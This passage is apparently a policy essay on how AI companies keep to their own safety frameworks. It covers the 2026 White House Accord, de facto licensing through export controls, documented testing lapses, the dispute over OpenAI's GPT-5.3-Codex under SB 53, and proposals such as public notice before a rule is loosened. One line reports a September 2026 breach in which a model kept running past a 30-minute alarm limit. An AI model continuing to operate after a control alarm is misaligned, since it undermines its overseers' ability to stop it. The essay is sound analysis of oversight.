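The federal government's main agreement with the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

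The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled which standards they will audit against. This is probably better than waiting, because hiring takes time, but the first audits may mainly check whether companies follow procedures they chose themselves. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, and suspects that OpenAI cites the Accord because Altman's own pledge was stronger.

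An executive order in June 2026 set up another voluntary arrangement, under which the government can get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't create a licence. But that month the Commerce Department used binding export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

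No outside assessor or state regulator has shown this kind of power over a release. But that power has little to do with holding a company to its framework, because the government can block a model that passed all of the company's own tests or accept one that should have failed them. The government's standard also isn't public, so a company can't plan its safeguards around it.

### What does the record show?

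Most documented lapses involve late tests or documents, or rules that changed at a convenient time for the company, and few involve a company ignoring a clear rule.

Anthropic reported its own early lapses when it announced version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some others without basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

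In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Its framework set no minimum time for outside testing, so the short testing period did not breach it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring those promises and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers. xAI had set itself a deadline of May 2025 to finish its safety framework, but missed it without public comment and published the framework in August.

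OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework the day before it released o3, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Both companies published their reasons. OpenAI found that o3 was below the High threshold in every category, so the new rules may not have affected the decision to release it. Anthropic's change mattered more because Claude Opus 4 was the first model that had to meet the standard. Both companies were following their policies on release day, but following a policy can be a weak constraint when the company can rewrite it shortly before a release.

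The most serious allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity capability. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI didn't have these safeguards and had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework.

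OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that this model couldn't, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The critics' reading seems better, since the cybersecurity rule has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that loses track of a long task is less likely to do damage by itself. But a company that believes its rule is too broad can amend it before the release. OpenAI interpreted the rule instead, and nobody outside the company had the authority to reject that interpretation.

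The September 2026 breach is simpler because OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for dealing with an alarm. Once OpenAI disclosed how long the model had kept running, anyone could see that it had exceeded the limit.

### Why following your own rules can reward vague ones

A legal duty to follow your own policy makes precise promises riskier. Suppose one company promises to finish outside testing at least 30 days before each release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first company has a 5% chance of missing its deadline each time, it has about a 64% chance of missing at least once in 20 releases (1 − 0.95²⁰), and missing by even a day would break the law. The second company could test for an afternoon and still argue that this was appropriate.

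A lawyer asked to reduce the risk to a company with specific commitments would suggest vaguer wording. Specific commitments also make lapses easier to identify. Anthropic's three-day delay is known because the company had promised to test every three months, checked whether it had done so, and reported the result. A company with no testing schedule would have no such delay to report, so counting violations would make the more careful company look worse.

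It is hard to say how much this has already happened. Before SB 53 took effect, xAI wrote that it "may utilize" its thresholds, so companies can be vague without a law prompting them. Anthropic removed many of its firmest promises weeks after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons and had been working on the change for a year. OpenAI's compliance document fits the pattern better, because OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements and it is full of phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable".

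Legislators could respond by setting minimum contents for frameworks. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use, but lets each company decide how strict to be. The EU's Code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers. Even so, a tier can still be open to interpretation. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control describes a model better than the most expert humans at "most complex projects", and two testers could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it.

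Another remedy is to have someone other than the company interpret its framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a regulator could treat an unclear safety rule the same way. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to clarify its cybersecurity rule before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

Outside assessors can help hold a company to its framework even if they have no legal power. Apollo proposes that companies make specific safety claims, which assessors then publicly try to verify or disprove. If a company claimed that its testing was "appropriate", the verdict would be "impossible to check", which would embarrass the company in a way that the vague claim alone does not. This works only if assessors have enough access to reach a verdict on the other claims, and Apollo says it lacks that access at OpenAI.

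Penalties could also be lighter for small lapses that companies report than for ones they hide. If a company paid nothing for a three-day delay it reported within a week, but the full $1 million for one it concealed, a precise schedule would be much less dangerous to publish. Similarly, aviation regulators already go easier on airlines and pilots who promptly report their own mistakes.

None of these measures would help much if a company could loosen a rule just before it applied. SB 53 requires a developer to publish an important change and its reasons within 30 days after making it, so a company could weaken a safeguard, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter because it required changes to appear in the public document before they took effect. A law could go further by requiring 30 days' public notice before a company loosens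 a rule, except in emergencies. Companies could still correct bad rules, but critics, staff and the board would have a month to object before the new ones took effect.
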